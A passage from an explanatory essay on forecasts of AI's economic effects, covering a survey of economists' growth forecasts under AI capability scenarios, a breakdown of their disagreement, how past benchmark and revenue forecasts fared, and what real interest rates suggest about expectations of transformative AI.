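In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. This removes high prices and frequent mistakes, two of the obstacles between test scores and useful work. But the scenarios don't specify how widely firms use AI, and the researchers reminded forecasters that regulation or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

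On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts for annual US growth in 2025–29 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The table compares the groups' overall forecasts, which don't assume a particular scenario, with their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
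|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2045–49 are the better guide to what people think very capable AI would do, because in the rapid scenario AI might not reach its full abilities until 2030, after the earlier forecast period has ended.

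The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. That is a large gain, but their median forecast for TFP growth in that scenario is 2.5% a year in 2045–49, about two and a half times the 2025 rate. AI that surpasses people at most tasks would therefore fall just short of the definition of transformative AI that requires TFP growth to at least triple. The median economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7%.

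Karger and colleagues summarise the economists' written reasons for expecting so little growth. Many pointed to the decades between the arrival of electricity, cars or computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Others mentioned the time needed to build power stations and data centres, an ageing population, trade wars, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. Forecasters whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some also doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that happened.

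### Splitting up the disagreement

Forecasters also gave a range for growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues converted each economist's answers into probability distributions and pooled them. For 2025–29, the pooled forecast had a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points and a variance (its square) of 2.23. The researchers then divided this variance into four parts, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

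| Source of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the economy grows within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement between them makes up only 16.4%, and about 98% of that concerns how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The figures for 2045–49 are nearly the same, and the other groups show the same pattern. Economists disagree more about employment. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance in their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, and disagreement about its abilities accounts for 0.2%.

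Even if these forecasters knew future benchmark scores perfectly, most of their disagreement would remain unresolved. If the 2030 scores revealed exactly which scenario would happen, the variance of forecast growth would fall by only 5.1% on average, equivalent to the standard deviation falling from 1.49 to about 1.46. If the scores indicated the rapid scenario, economists would become less certain about growth, because the standard deviation in that scenario is 1.98.

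A short calculation shows why AI's abilities matter so little here. If the rapid scenario has probability p and raises expected growth by d percentage points, uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes this much variance:

p(1 − p)d²

With p at 0.14 and d at about 1, this comes to 0.12, or roughly 5% of the total of 2.23. The part due to disagreement is the variance of the economists' probabilities times d². Their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so this part is 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, or 0.3% of the total.

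The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that the rapid scenario would add only about a percentage point to growth. If they all thought it would add ten points, the same differences in probability would contribute a hundred times as much variance, 0.64, which is more than the 0.36 that their disagreement about effects contributes now. So the survey shows that most of these economists think AI's abilities are unimportant for growth, but it doesn't show that they are right.

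Some disagreement about abilities may also remain within each scenario. One economist might imagine the rapid scenario with excellent robots and another with mediocre ones, and so expect different growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is limited, because forecasters who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards better software and worse robots.

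Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement, but probably not much. The median growth forecasts are 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one. If one economist thinks the slow scenario is twice as likely as the moderate one and another thinks the reverse, these medians imply expected growth of 2.2% for the first and 2.4% for the second, a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

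### Is the disagreement really about AI?

A few months earlier, METR economist Tom Cunningham had reviewed published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He argues that economists' low forecasts mostly assume that AI will stop improving, and that forecasters disagree much less about how quickly firms adopt AI or how well it can replace human work.

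The best-known low estimates fit his description. Aghion and Bunel base the share of tasks that AI can affect on what GPT-4 could do with additional software, and Acemoglu assumes costs stay at current levels when he estimates how many uses will be profitable. These calculations show how much AI at roughly its 2023 level would add to output once firms had adopted it. Someone who expects much better AI can accept every step and still forecast much faster growth.

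But an assumption that AI will stop improving can't explain the survey results. Karger and colleagues told economists to suppose that AI would surpass people at most tasks, and the median growth forecast rose only to 3.5%. In February 2026, the researchers put a shorter version of their questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers monthly questions about AI. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the figure in the main survey, but the economic forecasts hardly differed. This is only weak further support, because if the rapid scenario adds one point to growth, ten extra percentage points of probability should raise a forecast by just 0.1 points.

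Cunningham may still be right about the gap between economists and people like Amodei, who thinks growth of 10–20% a year is possible. The survey included few people with such views, and the researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. Amodei's "country of geniuses" might also be far more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations, and that forecasters may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

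The two findings are compatible because they concern different forecasts. Published estimates often differ because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, while the surveyed economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI with the same abilities. The survey is more relevant to whether benchmarks predict growth, since a forecaster who uses scores needs to know how a given level of ability would affect the economy. It also suggests that many economists would not change their growth forecasts much if scores rose faster than they expected.

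### How earlier forecasts turned out

Scores have risen faster than most people expected. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd, a writer on AI, was more optimistic than most forecasters but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved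 with AI in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

Part of Todd's error came from thinking in percentage points. He writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two steps are nearly equal on the log-odds scale, at 0.71 and 0.81. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year will guess too low, even if the underlying ability improves at a steady rate.

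Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey in which the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

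Some forecasters did much better, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also fairly close on three other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. People can evidently predict some scores reasonably well about a year ahead. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025, so it was possible to foresee the speed of progress in mathematics.

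Revenue forecasts also seem to have been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. But the figure widely quoted for OpenAI in September was $20 billion too high because of how partner sales were counted. If the July total was overstated by the same amount, the true figure was $80 billion, still below the year-end forecast.

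Even with the correction, the forecast for the end of the year was probably too low. OpenAI's lower figure of about $50 billion and the $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September add up to $115 billion. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so its revenue would be lower by OpenAI's method, but it would have to be at least 38% lower to bring the total down to $90 billion. The correction makes Todd's own forecast look worse, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and already suspected that this was too high.

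Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Someone who knew the 2026 benchmark scores two years in advance and raised their GDP forecast because of them would probably have been less accurate than someone who ignored them. This fits the economists' view that even very capable AI changes growth slowly, but two years of data can't rule out large, delayed effects.

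### What interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save. Either belief should push real rates up.

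In a standard model of saving, the relationship is roughly:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending in a year, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and nobody expects extinction. The real interest rate is then 3% if people expect their spending to grow by 2% a year, and 21% if they expect 20%.

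A small chance of fast growth raises interest rates much less. If investors see a 20% chance that growth will average 10% over the next decade, and otherwise expect 2%, the ten-year real rate is about 4.2%. That is only 1.2 points higher than if they were sure of 2% growth, and other influences on interest rates could explain a difference that small.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time, or investors were badly underestimating it. We can't tell from the rates alone which was true, or whether investors doubted that AI would become so capable or doubted that it would speed up growth.

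Rates have since risen. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that the US government was paying 5.43% on 30-year bonds in mid-October, before adjusting for inflation. If investors expected inflation of 2.5%, the real rate was about 2.9%, close to the ordinary-growth case in the example. Rates at this level are hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of 20% growth, but they are consistent with investors seeing a small chance of it.

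It is unclear how much of the rise is due to expected growth. Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be anticipating a productivity boom from AI. Robertson points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The companies' borrowing would raise rates even if their data centres turned out to be a poor investment.

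The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for keeping long-term interest rates high. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) notes that if AI had been holding rates up, they should have dropped when AI shares fell sharply in early November, but they barely moved. In October, however, Yardeni reported that long-term rates fell about 0.1 percentage points on a day of worries about AI and growth, despite two high inflation reports that would normally have pushed rates up. These two conflicting episodes can't settle the question, especially since investors often buy government bonds for safety when shares fall, which lowers rates whatever they think about AI.

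Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also challenges the theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but this depends on what they will be able to buy. If AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford it.

Interest rates can also depend on who receives the gains from AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect workers' share of national output to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, even if they expect the economy to boom. Their saving would hold interest rates down, so fairly low rates don't prove that people expect slow growth.
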